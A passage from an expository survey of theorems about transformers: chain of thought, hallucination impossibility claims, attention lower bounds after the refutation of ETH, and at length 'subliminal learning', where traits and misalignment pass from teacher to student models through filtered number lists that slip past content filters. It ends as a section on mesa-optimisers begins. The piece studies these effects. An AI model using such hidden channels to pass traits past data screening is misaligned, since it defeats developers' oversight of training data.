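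### Letting the model write out its reasoning

Altabaa and colleagues also ran GPT-5, now an older model, at medium reasoning effort. It solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity, majority and finding paths in graphs. The exceptions were bracket tracking, binary addition and one version of the lookup task. A limit on a single pass was therefore a poor guide to what the same model could do when it could write out its reasoning.

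Theorems on chain of thought predict that written steps should help. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of steps to the length of the input, $n$:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most L, the problems solvable with very little memory |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every regular language, including parity |
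| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows rely on constructed weights, average-hard attention and a modified layer normalisation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a related result by having each written step compute one gate of a circuit. Its example task is combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, a transformer without written steps can't do this at every length.

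Finding a path in a directed graph fits this theory well. Under similar conjectures, the problem is outside TC⁰, but a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ is enough to solve it. GPT-5 failed without reasoning and succeeded with it. However, the theorem doesn't imply failure on 128 nodes, and small transformers already failed on 8, so other obstacles may have contributed.

For parity, the theorems predict the success but don't explain the earlier failure, since parity is already in TC⁰ with no written steps. Hahn and Rofin offer a better explanation. A model can write down the parity of the bits so far, turning 1, 0, 1, 1 into 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step then depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, however long the string is. This keeps each step's sensitivity low, so the weights don't need to be as exact. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers this way, the solutions remained robust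 at lengths of around 300. Written steps can therefore make a task easier to learn even when a transformer could express it without them.

The theorems also let the number of steps grow as any polynomial in the input length, but a real model has a limited context window. If each step used one token, $n^2$ steps on a 1,000-token input would use a million tokens, about four times the 256,000-token window that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example.

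Written reasoning doesn't guarantee success on a problem that is easy in theory. Binary addition is in AC⁰, and the method taught in schools needs only one short step per digit, but GPT-5 still fell below the threshold. It ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of its answers, depending on the format, but excluding those answers wouldn't have changed the result.

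## Impossibility theorems cited against deployed systems

Writers cite some impossibility theorems to argue for much broader conclusions than a failure at parity. They claim that chatbots will always make things up, that agents can't be trusted with complicated work, or that a faster substitute for attention must be inaccurate. The main problem with the first two arguments is that a word such as "hallucinate" or "task" has a different meaning in the theorem than in the claim about the product. The third argument relied on an unproved assumption, which AI systems refuted in October 2026.

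### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning that a program can calculate its answer to any question. It represents the truth as another computable function, $f$, which gives the one correct answer to each question. A model hallucinates if it disagrees with $f$ on at least one question, however many correct answers it has trained on. This differs from the usual meaning of hallucination, which is presenting something false or invented as fact.

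The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose that every answer is a number and that a model trains on correct answers one at a time. Before each step, an adversary looks at the model's answer to the next question and declares the truth to be one higher:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
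| Model before training | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| After one correct answer | 5 | **2** | 9 |
| After two correct answers | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Declared truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The model memorises every answer it has seen but still gets the next one wrong. Continuing the table forever defines a function $f$ that the model cannot learn with any amount of training. This $f$ is computable, because a program can run the same training and add one to the model's answer. Xu and colleagues also prove a version that covers whole families of models at once, and a version in which each model makes infinitely many errors.

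The proof does not depend on neural networks. Even a pocket calculator that adds perfectly hallucinates in the theorem's sense if the correct answer to every sum is defined as one higher than the calculator's answer. Deployed models satisfy the theorem's main assumption, but so does every program that always gives an answer. The theorem is therefore no reason to trust language models less than other software.

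The theorem also doesn't show that a model is wrong about the actual world, because its $f$ is built to contradict the model, while real facts, such as the boiling point of water, don't depend on what a model predicts. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so its hallucinations carry over. That would matter if people asked chatbots to compute functions like $f$. One of their realistic examples is listing every string of a given length made from two characters. For length 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, and a chatbot may well stop early, but few people would call an unfinished list a hallucination. Inventing a court case is a more typical error, and it happens on questions with short answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover errors on problems within a model's computational abilities.

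Even infinitely many errors can be rare in practice. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would make infinitely many errors, but few users would ever see one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, provided that the training data are good and plentiful enough. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) lets a generator make errors forever but limits how often, and proves that a looser limit makes more collections of languages possible to generate. For some collections, an adversary can prevent the generator from ever producing a correct output. The error rate therefore depends on the task, and a product's rate has to be measured.

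Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for all computable models doesn't apply to one that gets outside information about the truth, for instance from a search engine. Citations often leave out these concessions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the theorem as proof of an innate limitation and recommends retrieval and human oversight. Both precautions are sensible, but the case for them depends on how often models err without them.

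Other theorems do bound the hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a bound for calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) explains that such a model must hallucinate at least as often as the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will invent birthdays at least about 20% of the time. This bound is much more informative than the diagonal argument because people can estimate it from the training data.

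The calibration assumption fits a base model, which has only been pretrained, better than a finished product. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the theory but argue that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure. A program that answers from a table of checked facts and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it isn't a calibrated predictor of text.

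Karpowicz proves a different kind of impossibility, about how a model combines its parts. The paper imagines attention heads and other components as bidders in an auction over the answer, and asks for four things:

- the components report what they know truthfully;
- the answer has no more confidence than they supplied;
- every relevant component takes part;
- the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

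No way of combining the components achieves all four properties if all the components compete over a fact they share, but the properties no longer conflict without that competition. Two further versions of the theorem, one for probability forecasts and one for a transformer's output scores, have separate assumptions, including a rule for crediting each component.

Averaging two forecasts illustrates the kind of excess confidence involved. Suppose two components give the word that actually comes next probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, their average loss is 1.20, while the loss of the averaged forecast, 0.5, is only 0.69. The gap of 0.51 would vanish if the components agreed. But this gap is also why averaging forecasts is useful, so hallucination is a strange name for it. Karpowicz accepts that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer and that the theorem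 doesn't prove any output false.

One of Karpowicz's examples shows how small the required sacrifice can be. A model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not on how the talks ended, and it could answer with exactly that. Karpowicz counts this answer as a sacrifice because users may find it unsatisfying, but most people worried about hallucination would welcome it.

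### Whether agents can do or check long computations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) conclude that a language model, or an agent that uses one, cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs. Attention compares every token with every other, so they estimate that a model performs about $N^2d$ operations on a prompt of $N$ tokens, with vectors of length $d$. The count does not depend on the prompt's content. For example, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt. Their theorem states that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" when given a task of size $n$ that takes time $n^3$ or more, with $n$ smaller than $N$.

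The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems can't be solved within a given amount of time but can be solved with more. Showing that a particular task is one of them takes a separate proof. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, which takes about $n^3$ steps by the schoolbook method, but faster methods have an exponent below 3. The example also fails by their own formula, because the matrices have to be in the prompt. Two 100-by-100 matrices fill at least 20,000 tokens, so $N^2$, the square of the prompt length, is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs one million multiplications.

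The formula is also a poor guide to the limit. Since $N$ is larger than $n$, a task's $n^3$ steps can exceed $N^2d$ only if $n$ is larger than $d$, which is 3,072 for Llama-3.2-3B. The formula therefore rules out no cubic task with fewer than 3,072 items. For the 17-token prompt, $N^2d$ is less than a million, but the measured operation count is over 100,000 times larger, mostly because the model multiplies each token's vector by its weights. The model may still fail to multiply the matrices correctly because training didn't produce suitable weights, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of failure.

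The argument's most serious error is applying a limit on one pass to a whole response, which can involve thousands of passes. A computer's processor also does little work per step but can run very long programs. Theorems about chain of thought account for the number of written steps, which *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) relates to the same classical hierarchy that Sikka and Sikka use.

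Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that written reasoning helps. One is that each step has the same limit as before, which is true but doesn't limit the number of steps. The other is that models' token budgets are too small for many complex tasks, which is a real constraint. They cite research at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, too many to write out within most budgets. But an agent with access to a computer can write and run a program of a few lines that prints them all.

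Tools also matter for checking. Sikka and Sikka argue that one agent often can't verify another's work, because verification can be harder than the task. Their example is a claimed shortest route through 20 cities, an instance of the travelling salesperson problem. Comparing that route with every alternative means examining about $6\times10^{16}$ routes. But they assume that the checker may not use any shortcut. The best known exact algorithms take roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities, multiplied by a modest factor. For 20 cities, $2^n$ is about a million, so an ordinary computer can easily do the check.

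Many other answers are easier to check than to find. An internal Claude model found the core of the result in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic then had the proof formalised in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The discovery shows that a limit on one pass implies little about a system that makes millions of passes and can send its work to a proof checker. It isn't a formal counterexample to Sikka and Sikka, since nobody knows the least computation that such a discovery requires.

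Sikka and Sikka write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and that combining models with more rigorous systems may reduce the limitations. Most deployed agents already make repeated calls and use tools, so this concession covers much of what the theorem was supposed to rule out. The remaining limit applies to a model that must answer immediately or with too little computation. It would be unwise to trust such a model's one-word verdict on a long calculation. For work that has no mechanical check, such as deciding whether a contract serves a client's interests, reliability is an empirical question that can't be settled with the theorem or Lean.

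### Attention and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis

Doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the number of comparisons in standard attention. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm's running time can grow substantially slower than quadratically on every input.

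SETH is a hypothesis about $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition mentions at most $k$ variables. With $v$ variables, exhaustive search tries $2^v$ assignments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cv}$ for some $c$ above zero. SETH is the stronger hypothesis that, for any fixed $d$ below 1, no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{dv}$ once $k$ is large enough.

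The orthogonal vectors problem connects satisfiability to attention. The problem is to decide, given two lists of $n$ vectors each, all of zeros and ones, whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about $n^2$ comparisons. To turn satisfiability into this problem, one splits the variables into two halves and lists every assignment of each half. Each half-assignment gets a vector with one entry per condition, which is 0 if the half-assignment already meets the condition and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each list, are then orthogonal exactly when their combined assignment meets every condition.

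With 40 variables, this replaces a trillion assignments with two lists of about a million. If someone could solve orthogonal vectors in time $n^{1.9}$, they could solve satisfiability in about $(2^{v/2})^{1.9}=2^{0.95v}$, which SETH rules out.

Duman Keles and colleagues then reduce orthogonal vectors to asking whether any pair has a dot product of at least $t$. They use one list as queries and the other as keys. In the simplest version, without the softmax's division, the output for query $a_i$ is

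$$Y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\big(2\ln n\; a_i^\top b_j\big)$$

If no pair reaches $t$, every output is at most $n\cdot n^{2(t-1)}=n^{2t-1}$. If some pair does, at least one output is $n^{2t}$ or more. With 1,000 vectors in each list, the two cases differ by a factor of at least 1,000, so even a rough calculation of attention would reveal the pair.

Later bounds covered more realistic settings. Alman and Song proved in 2023 that the difficulty of approximating attention depends on the size of the entries in the queries and keys. When the entries are small enough, a nearly linear-time algorithm is extremely accurate. Above a threshold, no algorithm can reach that accuracy in truly subquadratic time, such as $n^{1.9}$, if SETH holds. In September 2026, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues strengthened this result in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. They proved under SETH that when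 values lie between 0 and 1, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs than the 0.5 guaranteed by always answering 0.5. They also observed that essentially all earlier lower bounds for attention depended on SETH.

The hypothesis fell the next month. OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that refute ETH, and SETH implies ETH, so it fails as well. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves $k$-SAT for any fixed $k$ in time of about

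$$2^{O(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $v$, so it eventually drops below $cv$ for every positive $c$. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The refutation removes SETH as a reason to believe the attention bounds. An orthogonal vectors algorithm with an exponent of 1.9 would still solve satisfiability in $2^{0.95v}$ time, but this would not be a contradiction, because a faster algorithm now exists. Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true, since refuting a hypothesis doesn't refute what follows from it.

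The refutation has not led to a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, explains that the reduction goes only from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors, so a faster algorithm for satisfiability doesn't give one for orthogonal vectors. The conjecture that orthogonal vectors takes nearly quadratic time remains open. Researchers can assume it directly, and *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) notes that Alman and Song's bound then still holds. The bound by Haverbeck and colleagues strengthens the same proof, so it probably holds too.

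| Claim | Support before October 2026 | Support now |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes time $2^{cv}$ | Assumed as ETH | False |
| Orthogonal vectors takes nearly quadratic time | SETH | An open conjecture |
| Accurate attention on all inputs takes nearly quadratic time | SETH, through orthogonal vectors | The orthogonal vectors conjecture |
| Finding $k$ mutually connected points in a network of $n$ takes time that grows roughly like $n^k$ (up to a constant factor in the exponent) | ETH | Still open |

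Many other bounds that relied on ETH can be recovered in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms don't contradict. That hypothesis implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in time $2^{v^c}$ for any fixed $c < 1$. It is too weak to support the attention bounds, which assumed that satisfiability takes almost $2^v$ time. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a new hypothesis that would imply the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

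The conjecture has some independent support. Researchers have looked for a much faster algorithm for decades without success, and Chukhin proved a version of the conjecture for a restricted class of circuits. But a faster algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, also appeared that same October, and researchers had long conjectured that 3SUM takes nearly quadratic time as well. Decades of failed attempts are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed before, and anyone who cites an attention bound should now name the conjecture it depends on.

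The refutation changes very little for deployed models. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The bounds themselves never ruled out an algorithm that is a hundred times faster at every length, or one that is inaccurate only on unusual inputs. They concern the accurate calculation of softmax attention, not the quality of the text a model produces, so even a proof of SETH wouldn't have shown that models that mostly use linear attention, such as Kimi K3, must write worse.

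## Subliminal learning: a theorem beside experiments on large models

The people who cite a theorem to support claims about language models are usually not the ones who proved it. In *Subliminal Learning*, however, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) published experiments on large language models alongside a theorem that helps to explain them. They found that a model can acquire another model's traits by training on its output, even if that output seems unrelated to the traits. The theorem is true and consistent with the experiments, but it covers much simpler conditions and would have been consistent with almost any result.

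### Owls, numbers and digits

The experiment starts with two copies of one model. One copy, the teacher, gets a trait, for example through an instruction that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. The other copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction. After training, the student names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. A control student trains on numbers from a model that had no instruction.

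In the experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each teacher wrote 30,000 replies. The filter removed 23% to 38% of them, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. In an independent replication with this model, the probability of answering "owl" to one wording of the question rose from 66% to 93%. The student also named the owl as its least favourite animal about 1% of the time, which the original model almost never did, so part of the increase may come from the student being more likely to write "owl" in general.

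The same design transmitted misalignment through both numbers and written reasoning about maths problems. Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and kept only reasoning that looked harmless and reached the right answer.

Transmission mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights. This pattern suggests that the numbers didn't contain an ordinary hidden message about owls, because other capable models should have been able to learn from one too.

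Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, which also changes the extra outputs because they share the network's hidden layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on other inputs, such as random noise. It can then classify digits without having trained on any. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students averaged 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

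### One small step

Cloud and colleagues' theorem concerns a teacher and student with the same starting weights, $\theta_0$. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that turned these weights into the teacher's. On the student's training inputs, this changes the outputs by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. The student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the step is

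$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

The dot product of the two changes measures how far they point in the same direction:

$$\Delta_T^\top\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student can't step away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. A student whose teacher was trained to write "My favourite animal is the owl" would therefore never get worse at writing it. The proof also works for softmax outputs, and it isn't specific to language or transformers.

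The alignment can also be zero, although Cloud and colleagues write that such a step "necessarily moves the student toward the teacher". Take a model with two weights that outputs $ax_1+bx_2$, with both weights starting at 0. The teacher trains on the input (0, 1) and ends with $b=1$. The student trains on the teacher's outputs for (1, 0) and (2, 0), where $b$ has no effect. Both models output 0 for these inputs, so the student has no error to correct and its weights don't change, even though the theorem holds.

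Exact zeros are probably rare in large networks, but a small positive alignment can have nearly the same result. If the student's only training input is (1, 0.1), the teacher outputs 0.1, and the student's first step changes $a$ ten times as much as $b$. After enough steps, $a$ is about 0.099 and $b$ about 0.0099. The student matches the teacher's output on its training input but has acquired only about 1% of the teacher's change.

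### Why the theorem didn't predict the result

In an online discussion, one reader objected that the theorem allows the student to take a step almost perpendicular to the teacher's change, which many people would have expected from training on unrelated data. A commenter writing as one of the paper's authors replied that the theorem rules out half of the conceivable outcomes, those where the student moves away from the teacher, and that two language models had wrongly called these possible. The commenter added that the proof contains a formula for the amount of transmission, but agreed that "armed only with the theorem, I would not have predicted our results".

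That concession seems right. The theorem would have been equally true if the owl students had shown no change, so its agreement with the experiment is weak evidence that it explains the result. Researchers could test the explanation better by calculating $\|J\Delta_T\|^2$ for several traits and checking whether the traits with the largest values transmit best.

The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions:

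- The theorem's teacher has different weights from the student. The owl teacher has only a different prompt, so $\Delta_T$ is zero. (Fine-tuned teachers transmit their traits too.)
- The theorem covers one step, while the students train on thousands of examples.
- The theorem's student matches the teacher's full output distribution. The real students train on sampled tokens.
- The theorem assumes that nobody has filtered the teacher's outputs.
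- The theorem assumes plain gradient descent on all the weights. Most experiments on open models use Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, and LoRA, which adds a low-rank adapter to each weight matrix so that training can change it in only a few directions.

The last difference alone can reverse the guarantee. Suppose the teacher raises $a$ by 1 and lowers $b$ by 2, and the student trains on the input (1, 0.4). The teacher's output rises by 0.2. A gradient step raises $b$ by 0.4 times as much as $a$, which moves the student slightly towards the teacher overall. Adam's first step raises both weights equally, which moves the student away from the teacher. A step that trains only $b$ also moves the student away, because it raises $b$ and the teacher lowered it.

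### Alignment over many steps

If a network's outputs depended linearly on its weights and every step used the same inputs, the alignment would never become negative, but in a real network $J$ changes during training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also notes that when a teacher has moved far from the shared start, the student can match its visible outputs while drifting in directions unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

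Kitkana and Arora measured how closely the gradient for matching the extra outputs aligned with the gradient for classifying digits at every training step in the digit classifier. The cosine similarity was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees. When they removed the shared component on the positive steps, digit accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. A tiny but persistent alignment therefore seems to cause the effect in this network. However, the test left the negative steps in place, which pushed the student away from classifying digits. Removing the component at every step would have been cleaner.

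The process looks less steady in language models. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked traits during fine-tuning in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found sudden spikes, reversals and traits that never transferred. They suppressed transmission with liminal training, which penalises the student for departing from the original model's outputs, most strongly at the start. In Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier, the same method only reduced accuracy from 55% to 49%, so testing it on the toy model alone would have made it look almost useless.

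Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the effect accumulates in Qwen and Llama models. For each number list, they calculated how much more probable the teacher's instruction made it. This "preference gap" only weakly predicted the effect of one training step on a single list (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of the increase in correlation must come from averaging, because group averages are less noisy than single lists.

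Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about many steps, but it establishes little. It adds up the part of each update that the preference gap explains and assigns everything else to a remainder. It follows by arithmetic that the student must drift towards the trait if the first total exceeds the remainder, but whether it does is an empirical question.

### Sampled tokens

Sampling is the easiest difference between the theorem and the experiments to account for. On average, training on a teacher's unfiltered samples gives the same gradient as training on its full distribution, so sampling mainly adds noise. Liu and colleagues prove a related result, that the average preference gap of the teacher's own samples is at least zero, and is above zero whenever the instruction changes the teacher's replies at all.

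After every number, the teacher assigns a small probability to "owl". A list of sampled numbers doesn't include that probability, but a student that matches the teacher's full distribution can learn from it directly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on a teacher's probabilities for ordinary text that didn't mention the teacher's favourite animal. Transmission took fewer training steps than with sampled numbers. When they used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names, transmission fell sharply but didn't disappear. The student in the theorem therefore has more direct evidence of the trait than the student in the owl experiment, which makes the theorem's setting less mysterious.

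With sampled numbers, the signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different biases would continue a list differently. If a teacher biased toward owls would write 7 next and one biased toward cats would write 3, that token helps to identify the teacher. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of such tokens at around 5%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving them out of training eliminated the effect.

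How often each number appears can also carry the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no connection to the prompt or to each other. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transmission in Pythia models with 160 million weights, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion weights. In earlier work on larger chat models, similar changes had largely eliminated the effect.

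### Transmission through a steering vector

Divergence tokens locate the signal in the data but don't explain why learning those numbers would make a model like owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its activations. They took the average difference that the instruction makes to the teacher's activations, the kind of average that researchers already used for steering, and intervened on it:

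- When they removed this vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transmission disappeared.
- When they added it to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers transmitted the trait.
- When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared.

This account also helps predict which animal preferences are transmitted. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the success of directly steering the original model correlated with the strength of transmission at 0.75, and the four preferences that steering couldn't induce weren't transmitted. The account may also explain why different base models rarely affect each other, since the vector for "owl" in one model may have no meaning in a different one.

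Other results count against it as a general explanation. Tang and colleagues could no longer detect a link between steering and transmission in Pythia once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students imitated the steering vector when their teacher was steered but not when it was prompted. The main owl experiment used a prompted teacher. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect and that their results were less clear after longer training.

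They also found that the gradients on the teacher's numbers contain a small, consistent component along the vector, much as the theorem predicts. But neither plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, nor fine-tuning all the weights transmitted traits in their experiments. Nief and colleagues got transmission with stochastic gradient descent, and Tang and colleagues got it in Pythia with both plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning, using a much higher learning rate. The theorem's conditions are thus sufficient for transmission in some language models, though the effect is easier to find under other conditions.

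### The size of the effect

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA, because it vanished under full fine-tuning and was strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the peak at intermediate ranks came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transmission was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. More distinct examples strengthened transmission, so calling the effect an artifact is too dismissive, but full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a low-rank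 adapter. The theorem does not predict these effects of rank, learning rate and number of examples.

The effect can also depend on details of the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student trained on a cat-lover's numbers mentioned cats in 39% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 2.6% when the test had no system prompt. The original model's rate was 9.5%.

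*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In Qwen, the student of a Trump-loving teacher named Trump as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But training on numbers from elephant-, dog- and tiger-loving teachers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. These reversals show that the theorem's one firm conclusion, that the student never moves away from the teacher, doesn't carry over to language models. They don't refute the theorem, because the experiments don't meet its conditions.

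The need for a shared starting point has also weakened. Cloud and colleagues described the failures between different base models as consistent with the theorem. But a theorem that assumes shared weights implies nothing about models without them. Tang and colleagues varied what teacher and student had in common, and counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did:

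| Teacher and student (mostly Pythia, 160 million weights) | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start makes transmission much stronger in Pythia but isn't necessary. Brockers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the digit classifier. Students with newly randomised hidden layers could still learn to classify digits if they had enough extra outputs, but randomising the layer that produces the digit outputs reduced their accuracy to chance. They suggest that compatible output layers matter more than a shared start, but haven't tested this in language models.

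### Filtering the data

Cloud and colleagues warn that filtering may fail to prevent transmission "even in principle". The theorem supports only a narrow part of this warning. It holds for any inputs, so choosing harmless or unrelated prompts can't make the alignment negative, although it can make it zero, as in the two-weight example. The theorem no longer applies when a filter removes replies based on their content. For example, if the original model writes 7 half the time, the teacher writes it 60% of the time, and a filter discards half of the teacher's 7s, only about 43% of the remaining numbers are 7s. The student starts at 50%, so training on these numbers moves it away from the teacher.

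The evidence that filters fail comes from the experiments. Traits survived strict format checks, and neither language-model classifiers nor people reading the data could reliably detect them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a model with a preference for pandas from control lists, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. If the signal lies partly in how often each number appears across thousands of lists, inspecting lists one at a time is unlikely to find it.

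These results concern filters that screen for meaning or obvious patterns. Leaving out divergence tokens worked, which suggests that a filter can succeed if it removes the right tokens, but finding those tokens requires comparing the teacher with versions that have other biases. A developer worried about an unknown trait may not know which versions to compare. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate each token's influence on the student. One method mostly recovered the divergence tokens, but training on the tokens rated least influential sometimes transmitted as much of the trait as training on a random selection.

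Filters can also miss some of the meaning they are supposed to remove. In a related experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, the teacher answered everyday instructions, and a judge model was told the hidden preference and instructed to remove every trace of it. Students still acquired the preference, including some whose base model differed from the teacher's. Later investigation found that people and language models could often identify the preference from the remaining text.

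## Risk arguments that start from a theorem

Cloud and colleagues used their theorem to support a warning about one way of training models. Theorems about simple systems also appear in much larger warnings that language models may contain optimisers with their own goals, and that capable AI systems will tend to resist shutdown and seek power. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but the arguments go wrong later, when a word such as "optimiser" or "most" takes on a second meaning.

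### Mesa-optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimiser". It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for weights that lower a loss. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is also an optimiser, and its objective is called the mesa-objective.

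Something can behave usefully without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the designer who searched for a good way to do that.

Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is the objective a trained model may itself come to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate what they call pseudo-alignment with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would work in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

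The argument from toy transformers to language models has three premises:

1. A mesa-optimiser may skilfully pursue an objective that its developers didn't intend.
2. Toy transformers that learn to predict sequences run gradient descent on an inner loss, so they are mesa-optimisers.
3. Language models are also transformers that learn to predict sequences, so they are probably mesa-optimisers too.

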